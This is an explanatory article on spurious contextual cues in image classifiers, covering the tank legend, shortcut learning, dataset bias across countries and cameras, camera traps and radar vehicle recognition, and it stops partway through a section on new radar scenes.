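# Spurious Contextual Cues That Classifiers Carry from One Deployment to Another

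## What a spurious contextual cue is

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "tank" or "no tank" to a photograph. Developers train it on labeled examples, and training makes it rely more on whatever in those examples predicts the label. Often that includes something that accompanies the target but isn't part of it, such as the ground under a vehicle, the hospital that took an X-ray or the scanner that imaged a bag. Such a feature is a spurious contextual cue if its link to the label does not hold elsewhere. A classifier that relies on one can score very well where its developers built it and then fail in another region, hospital or checkpoint.

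The usual illustration is a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network (a classifier made of many adjustable numerical weights) to find camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers took 200 photographs, half of them with tanks, trained the network on 100 and tested it on the other 100. It classified every test photograph correctly. When the Pentagon tried its own photographs, the network did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

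The tank story probably never happened. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern collected decades of retellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, whether the cue was clouds, shadows or a darkroom accident, and which set of pictures was sunny. In an earlier search, described in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman found that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, introduced the story as a "legend" in a 1992 paper, but Hubert told it almost word for word without that warning in a book published the same year.

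The story may have grown out of a real event. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in an email that it came from him. He recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks in pictures. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. Nobody seems to have checked. Gwern guesses that the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who were classifying aerial photographs of tanks at the company Philco-Ford in the early 1960s, and that people who retold the story later presented Fredkin's suspicion as a finding. If the guess is right, the suspicion was probably wrong, because their system passed the images through a filter that discards absolute brightness, and Kanal remembered the project as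 a success that the Army made secret.

Gwern also quotes a real case, in which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was building a classifier for 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, with different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most affect the output, revealed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

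### The terms

An environment, also called a domain, site or theater, is the place, institution, sensor or period from which a set of data comes. A core feature, such as the shape of an insect's wings, keeps its relation to the label in every environment of interest. A spurious cue, such as Dietterich's bubbles, predicts the label in the training environments but has no stable link to it in others. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the world it represents, caused by how people collected the data. In Dietterich's case, the cause was the habit of photographing one box at a time.

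Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on a cue that works on the usual test data but that the designers did not mean it to use. Carryover, a narrower term, is continued reliance on a spurious cue after the model has moved to an environment where the cue no longer holds. Dietterich's classifier had learned a shortcut, but he caught it in the laboratory, so there was no carryover.

Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the range of the tides, which correlates with how bright the night is because the phase of the moon drives both. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet one predicts the other dependably. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers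 instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a human would not use it, or because it did social harm. For a classifier about to move to a new deployment, failure on new data matters most, and anyone with labeled data from a second environment can check for it.

By that definition, whether a cue is spurious depends on where the classifier will be used. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the photograph predicts cancer. Press coverage of one skin-cancer classifier reported that it had learned this correlation. Gwern doubts that this would do harm in practice, because dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring worrying lesions. That seems fair for clinics with the same habit, but in a clinic that measures every lesion, or none, whether a ruler appears doesn't help predict cancer.

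Better data collection removes only some of these cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so even a perfectly representative sample of bird photographs would link the background to the label. But if a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, the link between signature and label comes from how the pictures were collected, and more careful collection could remove it.

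### Why a random test set hides the problem

Developers normally split their labeled data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This guards against memorization, because a model that had only memorized its training examples would fail on the rest. But it doesn't guard against a spurious cue, because both parts come from the same environment and contain the same cue, in the same relation to the label. In the tank story, the 100 test photographs came from the same cloudy and sunny days as the 100 training photographs.

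Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three can succeed on a random test split, so test accuracy can't show which one the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues placed the shapes in other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by position.

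People expect shape to be the intended rule, but nothing in the training data marked it as such. The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can take. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this one, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image.

Evaluating a classifier therefore requires measuring both internal accuracy, which is accuracy on unseen data from the training environments, and external accuracy, which is accuracy on data from other environments. A random split measures only internal accuracy.

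### A worked example

An invented example shows how large the gap can get and why a developer would see nothing wrong at home. Half of a set of photographs show a tank, and the classifier uses two yes-or-no features. The core feature, shape, agrees with the label 85% of the time in every environment. It is sometimes wrong because trees hide part of the vehicle. The other feature, mud on the ground, agrees with the label 95% of the time at home. The two features' errors are independent.

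A feature that agrees with the label with probability p carries evidence worth ln(p/(1 − p)), its log-odds. For shape that is ln(0.85/0.15), about 1.73. For mud it is ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94. With independent errors and equal numbers of tanks and non-tanks, the best possible predictor adds the two values, counting each as positive if the feature indicates a tank and negative if it does not. If shape and mud conflict, the sum always takes the sign of the mud. In 10,000 photographs from home the cases fall out like this:

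| | Mud agrees with label | Mud disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 8,075 | 425 |
| Shape disagrees with label | 1,425 | 75 |

The features conflict in 1,850 photographs, and the mud is right in 1,425 of them, or 77%. A predictor that follows the mud gets 9,500 photographs right, and one that follows the shape gets 8,500. Anyone choosing between them on a random test split would pick the mud, and for use at home that is the correct choice. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a related result for a class of regression models: reliance on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. (Training often selects such cues even when the core feature would suffice, which this example does not explain.)

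In a new deployment where mud is equally common with and without tanks, the predictor that follows mud scores 50%. It scores 5% where the relation is reversed and mud agrees with the label only 5% of the time. The predictor that follows shape still scores 85% in both places.

The home predictor's confidence can also be wrong. When shape and mud agree, their log-odds sum to about 4.68, or 99% certainty. This is accurate at home, but in the reversed environment the predictor is right in only 23% of such cases.

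### Three reasons for failure in a new place

A fall from 95% to 50% suggests a carried cue but isn't enough to establish one. The score could also fall because the tanks look different in the new region or because there are far fewer of them. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

The strongest evidence that a model relies on a carried cue comes from changing the cue while leaving the target alone. For example, researchers can paste the same tank onto mud and then onto sand. If the output changes with the ground, the model relies on the ground. To show that this reliance caused the failure in the new environment, researchers also need to find that the errors there are concentrated in images where the ground doesn't match the label. Background-only tests, in which researchers train and test a model on images with the target removed, give weaker evidence. Success on these tests shows that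 the background predicts the label, but a model given the whole image may not use the background.

An appearance change is a change in how the target itself looks. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a model for outlining brain tumors that is trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, then used on ordinary clinical scans of patients of other ages. The images differ in quality, and brains differ in size and appearance with age. These differences could lower accuracy even if the model used no spurious cue. When the target can be cut out of its surroundings, placing targets from the new environment on backgrounds from the old one tests whether the new surroundings caused the errors. If the errors persist, the surroundings did not cause them. This test is harder with medical images because the scanner affects how both the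 tumor and the background look.

Castro and colleagues' patients also differ in how often they have each type of tumor. This is a change in prevalence, the share of cases in an environment that carry the label. It can change a classifier's measured performance even when each kind of case looks the same as before. Take a classifier that catches 90% of diseased cases and clears 80% of healthy ones. At a prevalence of 50%, its accuracy is 85% and 82% of its alarms are correct. At a prevalence of 10%, its accuracy is 81% and only a third of its alarms are correct. According to *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), accuracy is among the most common measures in medical image analysis despite this dependence. Correcting for a change in prevalence can require only modest work. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists the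 steps that need attention: recalibrating the model's probabilities, resetting the rule that turns scores into decisions, and reconsidering how to measure performance.

Researchers can check for a prevalence effect by reweighting the new data to the old prevalence and seeing whether the lost accuracy returns. They can also use the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC always compares one positive with one negative, prevalence does not affect it as long as the mix of cases within each class stays the same. A large fall in AUC therefore means that something besides prevalence has changed.

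*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that corrections meant for a change in prevalence may badly damage a model when the images have changed instead. It offers a method for identifying whether prevalence, the images, or both have changed, without labels from the new hospital. This helps in choosing a repair, but a change in the images could be a carried cue or an appearance change, and the method does not distinguish between them.

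*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses some labeled data from the new place to compare the model's errors on the kinds of input that both places share. A drop in performance on those shared inputs must come from a changed relation between input and label. The rest of the drop comes from inputs that are more common in one place than the other. A carried cue can contribute to either part. A clearly visible cow on sand is a cow in both places, so if a model trained on cows in pastures misses it, the error comes from an input that was rare in the original place. In the invented tank example, the relation between input and label changes: a tank shape without mud is usually not a tank in the original place, but it is a tank 85% of the time where mud is uninformative. The split narrows the search, but someone still has to alter the suspected cue and see whether the output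 changes.

Much of the evidence on how far accuracy falls between environments comes from WILDS, a public collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled to test models on environments absent from training, such as new hospitals, wildlife cameras and regions. They chose datasets in which performance drops substantially and left out others in which it hardly dropped, so WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often moving a model to a new environment lowers its performance. The size of a drop also does not identify its cause.

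## Photographs from different countries and cameras

Photographs contain enough possible spurious cues that a classifier can often tell which collection a picture came from. In a game they called "Name That Dataset", described in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of 12 object recognition datasets and trained a simple classifier to identify the source of each image. If all 12 were fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could only guess and would be right about 8% of the time. The best version was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

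Some of that is unsurprising, because one dataset held mostly city streets and another mostly single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from the pictures in five datasets. The classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, another had many racing cars, and in a third, small objects often hid part of the car.

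They also trained car classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. Across six datasets, the classifiers averaged 53.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on the others. Part of such a gap can come from differences in how hard the test sets are. A classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the other datasets, because two of them were much easier.

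Torralba and Efros also tested car and person detectors against negative examples, which are pictures without the target object, from all six datasets instead of only the home dataset. Performance fell by about 20% for three of the datasets. A detector trained to separate cars from only a narrow range of other things can mistake unfamiliar things for cars.

### What the signatures consist of

Datasets have since grown from thousands of images to billions, and their creators have tried to make them more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three large collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr; Conceptual Captions, with captioned images from across the web; and DataComp, drawn from an archive of web pages. They trained a neural network on a million images from each. The network identified the source of unseen images correctly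 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

Liu and He also ran a control in which they split one dataset at random into three. The network could memorize which training image belonged to which part, but on unseen images it did no better than chance. So the high score on the real datasets must come from a difference between them.

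Researchers disagree about what the difference is. Liu and He thought it went beyond technical traces such as compression, because accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% when they added noise, blurred the images or altered the colors. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed different kinds of information and trained a new network each time. The networks scored 82.0% with full images, 73.2% with only the outlines of objects, and 48.5% with only the average color of each picture. A text model given one-sentence, AI-generated descriptions of the pictures scored 63.8%. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the datasets differ substantially in what they show and in the shapes of the objects.

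Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute this to image size instead. Developers resize all images to a common size before training, which leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Typical image sizes differ among the three collections. To test whether networks use the traces, they generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Three networks trained on the real photographs assigned between 75% and 83% of these textures to DataComp. New networks given only the distortion from resizing, with the picture itself subtracted, scored 88% to 89%, higher than with the pictures included.

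They then used a program to sort the real images into three groups by content, without giving the program the dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets only 46.95% of the time, from which Saleknia and Sabokrou concluded that earlier work had greatly overstated the differences in content. That conclusion seems too strong. Sorting finds the largest divisions among images, such as animals versus buildings, and these need not match the datasets even if content differs reliably between them. Written descriptions also carry little trace of resizing, yet Zeng and colleagues could identify the source from descriptions in nearly two-thirds of cases. The datasets probably differ in both content and resizing, and networks use whichever differences are available. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves found differences in content among the images that their program had grouped correctly: mostly people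 and indoor scenes in Conceptual Captions, product photographs in DataComp, and landscapes, streets and vehicles in YFCC.

### When a camera trace misleads a model

A signature becomes a spurious cue only when it is related to the label, for example when most pictures of one class come from one kind of camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for 47 image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers that other programs use for recognition or search. One well-known encoder is CLIP, which learned by matching images from the web to their captions.

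The encoders' embeddings contained information about how each picture was made. A simple classifier identified the amount of compression from the embeddings of CLIP-like encoders more than 80% of the time. It also identified the camera's manufacturer more often than chance, even when Ramos and colleagues masked 95% of the picture to keep the classifier from relying on the subject.

The researchers then classified each test picture by finding the most similar training images. When they assigned compression settings at random, accuracy usually fell only slightly. In another arrangement, the training images of the correct class had a different setting from the test picture, while all those of wrong classes had the same setting as the test picture. Accuracy then fell sharply for some encoders, most of all for CLIP-like ones. The trace of the compression setting was present in both arrangements,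 but it greatly reduced accuracy only when it was tied to the label.

Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Encoders then had to find a given picture's partner in a collection. They did worse when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the given one, in some cases dropping from nearly perfect performance to below 85%. Because the object stayed the same and only the camera type changed, this is direct evidence that the encoders respond to the camera. However, the setup is artificial, and the experiment does not trace any failure in actual use to this cause.

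### Where the photographs come from

A picture's country of origin can also become tied to a label. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated where the pictures came from in two datasets widely used to train image classifiers. They could locate about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. More than 32% of those came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. China supplied 1% and India 2%. They could locate a smaller share of ImageNet, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

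More recent datasets are much larger but still uneven. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify the country in English captions from three web collections, for 20 common subjects such as houses and flags. Of the pictures that could be placed, 48.0% were from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from African countries and 1.8% from South American countries. Language explains part of this imbalance, as South America's share was 26.4% among Spanish captions in one of the collections. These figures cover only captions that mention a place, so they are not directly comparable with those from 2017.

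Shankar and colleagues also tested performance, since a classifier trained on an uneven dataset doesn't necessarily perform unevenly. They asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched various labels and came from a community the workers identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labeled their pictures of bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armor. The cause of these errors is unsettled. A change in appearance is the natural explanation, since the grooms' clothes differ from those in the training pictures, but saliency maps highlighted the groom's face and not his clothes in every case the researchers examined.

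### Soap and its surroundings

Photographs of household objects make the possible causes easier to separate. The Dollar Street project photographed ordinary belongings in homes around the world and recorded each family's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems on the project's photographs of 117 kinds of object, from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, in the versions available in February 2019. A system counted as correct if human judges agreed that one of its top five labels matched the object.

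All six classifiers were more accurate on photographs from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for families with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

In one example, Microsoft's system labeled a picture of soap from a home in Nepal as food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich, and the other systems also suggested food. For a picture of soap from a British home, Microsoft's labels included toilet and sink, Amazon's included sink and faucet, and IBM's included soap dispenser. Even for the British picture, several labels described a bathroom rather than the soap.

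A classifier may fail on soap for at least two reasons, and both can apply at once. The first is a change in appearance. A bar of soap doesn't look like a pump bottle, so a model that learned mostly from bottles may miss a bar wherever it lies. The second is carryover of a context cue. The model may recognize soap partly by the sink next to it and fail in homes where people keep soap somewhere else. As with the tank on mud and on sand, photographing the same bottle beside a sink and on a bare table would show whether the model relies on context. If it misses a bar in both places, the bar's appearance is the problem.

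DeVries and colleagues inspected examples and thought that differences in appearance and context both contributed to the gap. They gave dish soap as an example of the first and toothbrushes in homes without bathrooms as an example of the second. Their explanation is plausible, but inspecting examples doesn't show how much of the gap comes from carryover.

Part of the gap also comes from the labels. Dollar Street often labels an object by its use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor household may be a pot that keeps things cool. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, used AI models to identify the object in each picture and found that the object didn't match the label in 38.25% of cases on average. In a picture from Malawi, the "toothpaste" was charcoal. A model that answers "charcoal" is correct, but a strict comparison with the label counts the answer as an error.

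Nwatu and colleagues replaced the labels with descriptions of what each object is for, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for a bed. With CLIP, this narrowed the performance gap between high-income and low-income homes by a median of 6 percentage points. The remedy for that part of the gap is a better description of the task, so removing a background cue would not help.

### Newer datasets and models

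For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, so that the pictures would be easier to compare. The resulting dataset, also called GeoDE, has 61,940 images. The instructions asked for a well-lit object that filled at least a quarter of the picture with nothing in front of it. This gives the surroundings less influence than in an ordinary snapshot, but doesn't remove them.

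CLIP was still more accurate on pictures from Europe (85.8%) than on pictures from Africa (78.7%). The gaps between regions were often larger for single objects. CLIP recognized 95% of stoves in the Americas but only 67% in East Asia, and over 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa.

Stoves look different around the world. Ramaswamy and colleagues noted that stoves with one or two burners came mostly from Africa and Southeast Asia, and that ImageNet's stoves looked less used. Because the stove takes up so much of the picture, a change in its appearance is the likelier cause, but the one- and two-burner stoves don't explain the low score in East Asia.

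Ramaswamy and colleagues made their training data more varied by adding GeoDE pictures to ImageNet pictures, which raised accuracy by 20.9% on other GeoDE pictures and by 9.0% on Dollar Street. The Dollar Street result is more informative because that dataset has different photographers and its own visual characteristics.

Better models have not reliably closed the gap. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared 98 models, from early networks to the largest versions of CLIP available to them. As accuracy on ImageNet rose, accuracy on Dollar Street's European pictures rose almost twice as fast as on its African pictures. The gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, reaching 17.0 percentage points. On GeoDE, higher ImageNet accuracy did not predict a smaller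 gap.

The tripling is less serious than it sounds, because a model that recognizes few objects anywhere can't have a large gap between regions. Even so, African households gained less from a decade of progress. In early experiments, Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model on more representative pictures, which reduced the regional gap by more than two-thirds on both datasets.

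Another possible remedy is simply more data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models of the same design on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs of images and text from the web. Each model processed 100 billion examples in total, so those with smaller datasets saw the same pairs repeatedly. The error rates of their largest model, in percent, were:

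| Task | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object (ImageNet) | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Name the object (GeoDE) | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Name the object (Dollar Street) | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Name the place of origin (Dollar Street) | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

A hundred times more data reduced the error on Dollar Street's objects by only 2.6 percentage points. That error is about ten times the error on GeoDE, which has fewer categories and clearer pictures, so neither figure alone is a good measure of how well a model works outside Europe and North America. The same increase in data reduced the error in guessing where a Dollar Street picture came from by 10.9 points, measured after the model saw ten labeled examples per place. The models learned much more about how places look than about the objects in them. A model could use this knowledge as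 a context cue, but we can't tell from the error rates whether it does.

Wang and colleagues report that the larger dataset reduced disparities in error between groups, which they measured by income on Dollar Street and by region on GeoDE. By contrast, *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting accuracy on new data, compares many models and reports that better models improved at every income level on Dollar Street but gained more percentage points in higher-income homes. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data, while *STAMP* compares models that differ in many respects. More data may narrow the gap even if better designs do not. The choice of data also matters, because Wang and colleagues found that a common filter, which uses CLIP to keep only images that fit their captions well, reduced the dataset's cultural diversity.

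### Camera traps

Household photographs from two countries differ in objects, rooms, cameras and labels all at once, so wildlife photographs allow a cleaner comparison. Biologists leave cameras called camera traps in one place to photograph passing animals automatically. Since a camera trap doesn't move, all its pictures share the same rocks, trees and angle of view. If coyotes often pass one camera and rabbits another, a classifier can get many pictures right by recognizing the location.

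*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) separates the data by camera because a random split would hide a model's reliance on contextual cues. It introduces a dataset from twenty camera traps in the American Southwest, with a handful of locations used for training and others held out for testing. Models performed poorly at the new locations, and the problem was worse for classification (naming the species) than for detection (finding the animal in the picture).

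This is what one would expect if classifiers relied on the fixed backgrounds. A detector has to separate the animal from its background, whereas a classifier that receives the whole picture can use the background as a clue to the species. But a new location also has different lighting, and each species may be more or less common there. The animals may also be harder to see. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the same dataset, lists dark and blurred pictures, animals partly hidden by plants, and animals very close to the lens. These problems also occur at the training locations, so they explain a fall in accuracy only if they are more frequent at the new ones. Showing that the background is responsible would require a test like the one described for the tanks, with the same animal placed in front of different backgrounds.

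Moving a model to another region can expose it to species that were missing from its training labels, which it can't name even if it ignores the background entirely. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because the background changes and new species appear. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) deliberately combined both difficulties in a competition whose test region had a partly different set of species. One has to separate out the effect of unfamiliar species before attributing any of the accuracy drop on such data to the carryover of contextual cues.

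Beery and colleagues proposed a remedy for both problems. A general detector, trained on pictures from many places, first finds the animals. Biologists then label a small set of pictures from the new region and train a classifier for the species that live there. The competition's organizers likewise gave entrants a ready-made detector. Once a detector has found an animal, a program can crop the picture around it, removing most of the background. *WildIng* uses cropped pictures to study classifiers moved between the African savanna and the American Southwest. Cropping reduces what a classifier can learn from the location, but some ground or vegetation usually remains around the animal, and the light and the camera still affect how the animal looks.

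## Radar images of military vehicles

Researchers who study vehicle recognition in radar images have tried to measure how much the background contributes to a classifier's errors by hiding either the vehicle or the ground around it. The camera-trap studies did not measure this.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes received along its path, which gives as much detail as a much larger antenna would. It works at night and through clouds. A vehicle appears in the image as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulses did not reach. Radar engineers call the echoes from the surrounding ground and plants "clutter". Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that untrained people can't tell one vehicle from another in such images.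 A misleading cue in the background is therefore harder to notice than a sunny sky in a photograph.

### The ground in MSTAR

Much of the research on this task uses MSTAR, a collection of radar images that the US military released in the 1990s. The usual version contains ten vehicles, including tanks, troop carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Developers train on images from a depression angle of 17°, which is how far below the horizontal the radar points, and test on images from 15°. Neural networks now score about 99%.

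Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, report that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on the MSTAR dataset, although most of its public images come from a single grassland site. The ground at that site seems to differ slightly from one vehicle to the next, in ways that repeat from the training images to the test images, so a classifier could use the ground to identify the vehicle. Nobody outside the project can say exactly why the ground differs in this way, because the relevant details of the collection are not public.

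Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces warnings about classifiers' reliance on background clutter to two papers, by Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and by Schumacher and Schiller in 2005. The papers showed that several recognition methods got high scores by using clutter shared by the training and test images, and warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone and reached over 40% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The same year, Heiligers and Huizing used a saliency map on a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles.

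Belloni and colleagues trained a network on full images, then blacked out parts of the test images. According to Shaya, accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they hid the clutter, and to 27% when they hid the vehicle itself. Hiding the shadow had the least effect. Some of the drop may come from the blacking-out, since the network had not been trained on images with large black areas. Geng and colleagues avoided that problem by replacing the clutter in test images with other clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. Their test is close to pasting the same tank onto mud and then onto sand, and the result is good evidence that networks trained on MSTAR use the ground.

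### Dividing the credit among regions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used the Shapley value to measure, as a single number, how much each part of the image contributes to the network's score for the correct vehicle. The parts are the clutter (C), the target vehicle (T) and its shadow (S). The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here, the parts are the members and the score is the winnings.

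Let v(C,T) be the score when the clutter and the target keep their real pixels and noise replaces the shadow, and let v(∅) be the score when noise replaces everything. The contribution of clutter is then

⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket gives the increase in the score when the clutter is added to a particular set of other regions. The weights make the sum an average over every order in which the three regions could be added.

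In eight networks, ground clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contributions, and in four of them its share was larger than the vehicle's. All eight scored above 92% on the test images, and the most accurate, at 98.2%, relied on clutter the most.

Li and colleagues traced part of the cue to the ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to the clutter's. This ratio differs between vehicle types, and the pattern is similar in the training and test images. They rescaled the clutter so that this ratio varied at random within the same narrow range for every type. This reduced the clutter's contribution, which confirms that the ratio was one source of the cue. Larger networks still relied on clutter afterward, probably because rescaling leaves its texture intact. The ratio also depends on the vehicle's brightness, so this part of the cue doesn't come only from the ground.

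### Hiding the vehicle in newer data

Liu and colleagues created ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR, which they criticized partly for its false correlation between target and background. They flew a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. In November 2026, Shaya published a test of whether the newer dataset had the same problem, using ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

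Shaya placed a square over the center of the vehicle in each image and compared four kinds of input:

- The full input is the whole image.
- The background-only input has the square blacked out, so that the vehicle is gone.
- The target-only input has everything outside the square blacked out.
- The mask-position input contains no radar data, only a map of which pixels the background-only input would hide.

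The square could reveal where a vehicle is but not how large it is, because the square is the same size for every vehicle in a dataset. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are often off-center, so if buses tended to be on the left, a network could use position to recognize them. The mask-position input measures how much this would help.

Shaya trained a separate network for each input, with the same masking in training and testing, so the black areas were familiar. The contrast of each masked image depended only on its visible pixels, which kept the hidden vehicle's brightness from affecting how the ground looked. Shaya also trained every network three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. The results varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 1.3 percentage points or less. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

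| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Target only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Mask position only | – | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For the background-only MSTAR images in the table, a square of 96 by 96 pixels was blacked out of each 128 by 128 image. The classifier still identified the vehicle 73.3% of the time from the remaining frame, which was 16 pixels wide. Blacking out a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels gave almost the same result, 74.9%, so the information is spread through the clutter and not concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch still scored 61.8% with the larger square hidden, compared with 80.6% on full images.

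On ATRNet-STAR's random split, the network still classified 63.3% of images correctly with the vehicle hidden, 25 times the rate expected from guessing. The position of the mask explains little of this, but the way the dataset is divided may explain more. The radar recorded each view in four polarizations (combinations of the orientations of the waves sent and received), which produced nearly identical images. A random split puts some of these in the training set and others in the test set. A network can therefore do well by recognizing a particular patch of ground, without learning anything about where such vehicles usually stand.

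The square may also leave part of the vehicle's shadow visible. At a depression angle of 15°, a shadow on flat ground is almost four times as long as the vehicle is high, so its tip can stick out. Shadows can help identify vehicles, and Heiligers and Huizing reached 77.0% on MSTAR from the shadow alone. However, the larger MSTAR square hides more of the shadow than the smaller one and gave similar results, which suggests that shadows are not the main source of information there. Shaya used only one square size for ATRNet-STAR, so the contribution of shadows is less clear for that dataset.

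The target-only scores show that neither dataset requires a network to use the surroundings. On MSTAR, hiding the surroundings lowered the score of Shaya's network by less than one percentage point. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) found that two older networks even did better on MSTAR as more of the surroundings were removed. The background can raise or lower a network's score on the usual test, depending on the network and its training.

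### What happens in a new scene

The last two columns of the table give better evidence of whether a network uses the ground when the vehicle is also in the image. ATRNet-STAR has an official split with the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training and the city, factory and woodland for testing. On full images, Shaya's network scored 96.8% on unseen images from the training scenes and 22.8% on images from the new ones. The networks that Liu and colleagues tested on the same split scored between 12.9% and 33.6%.

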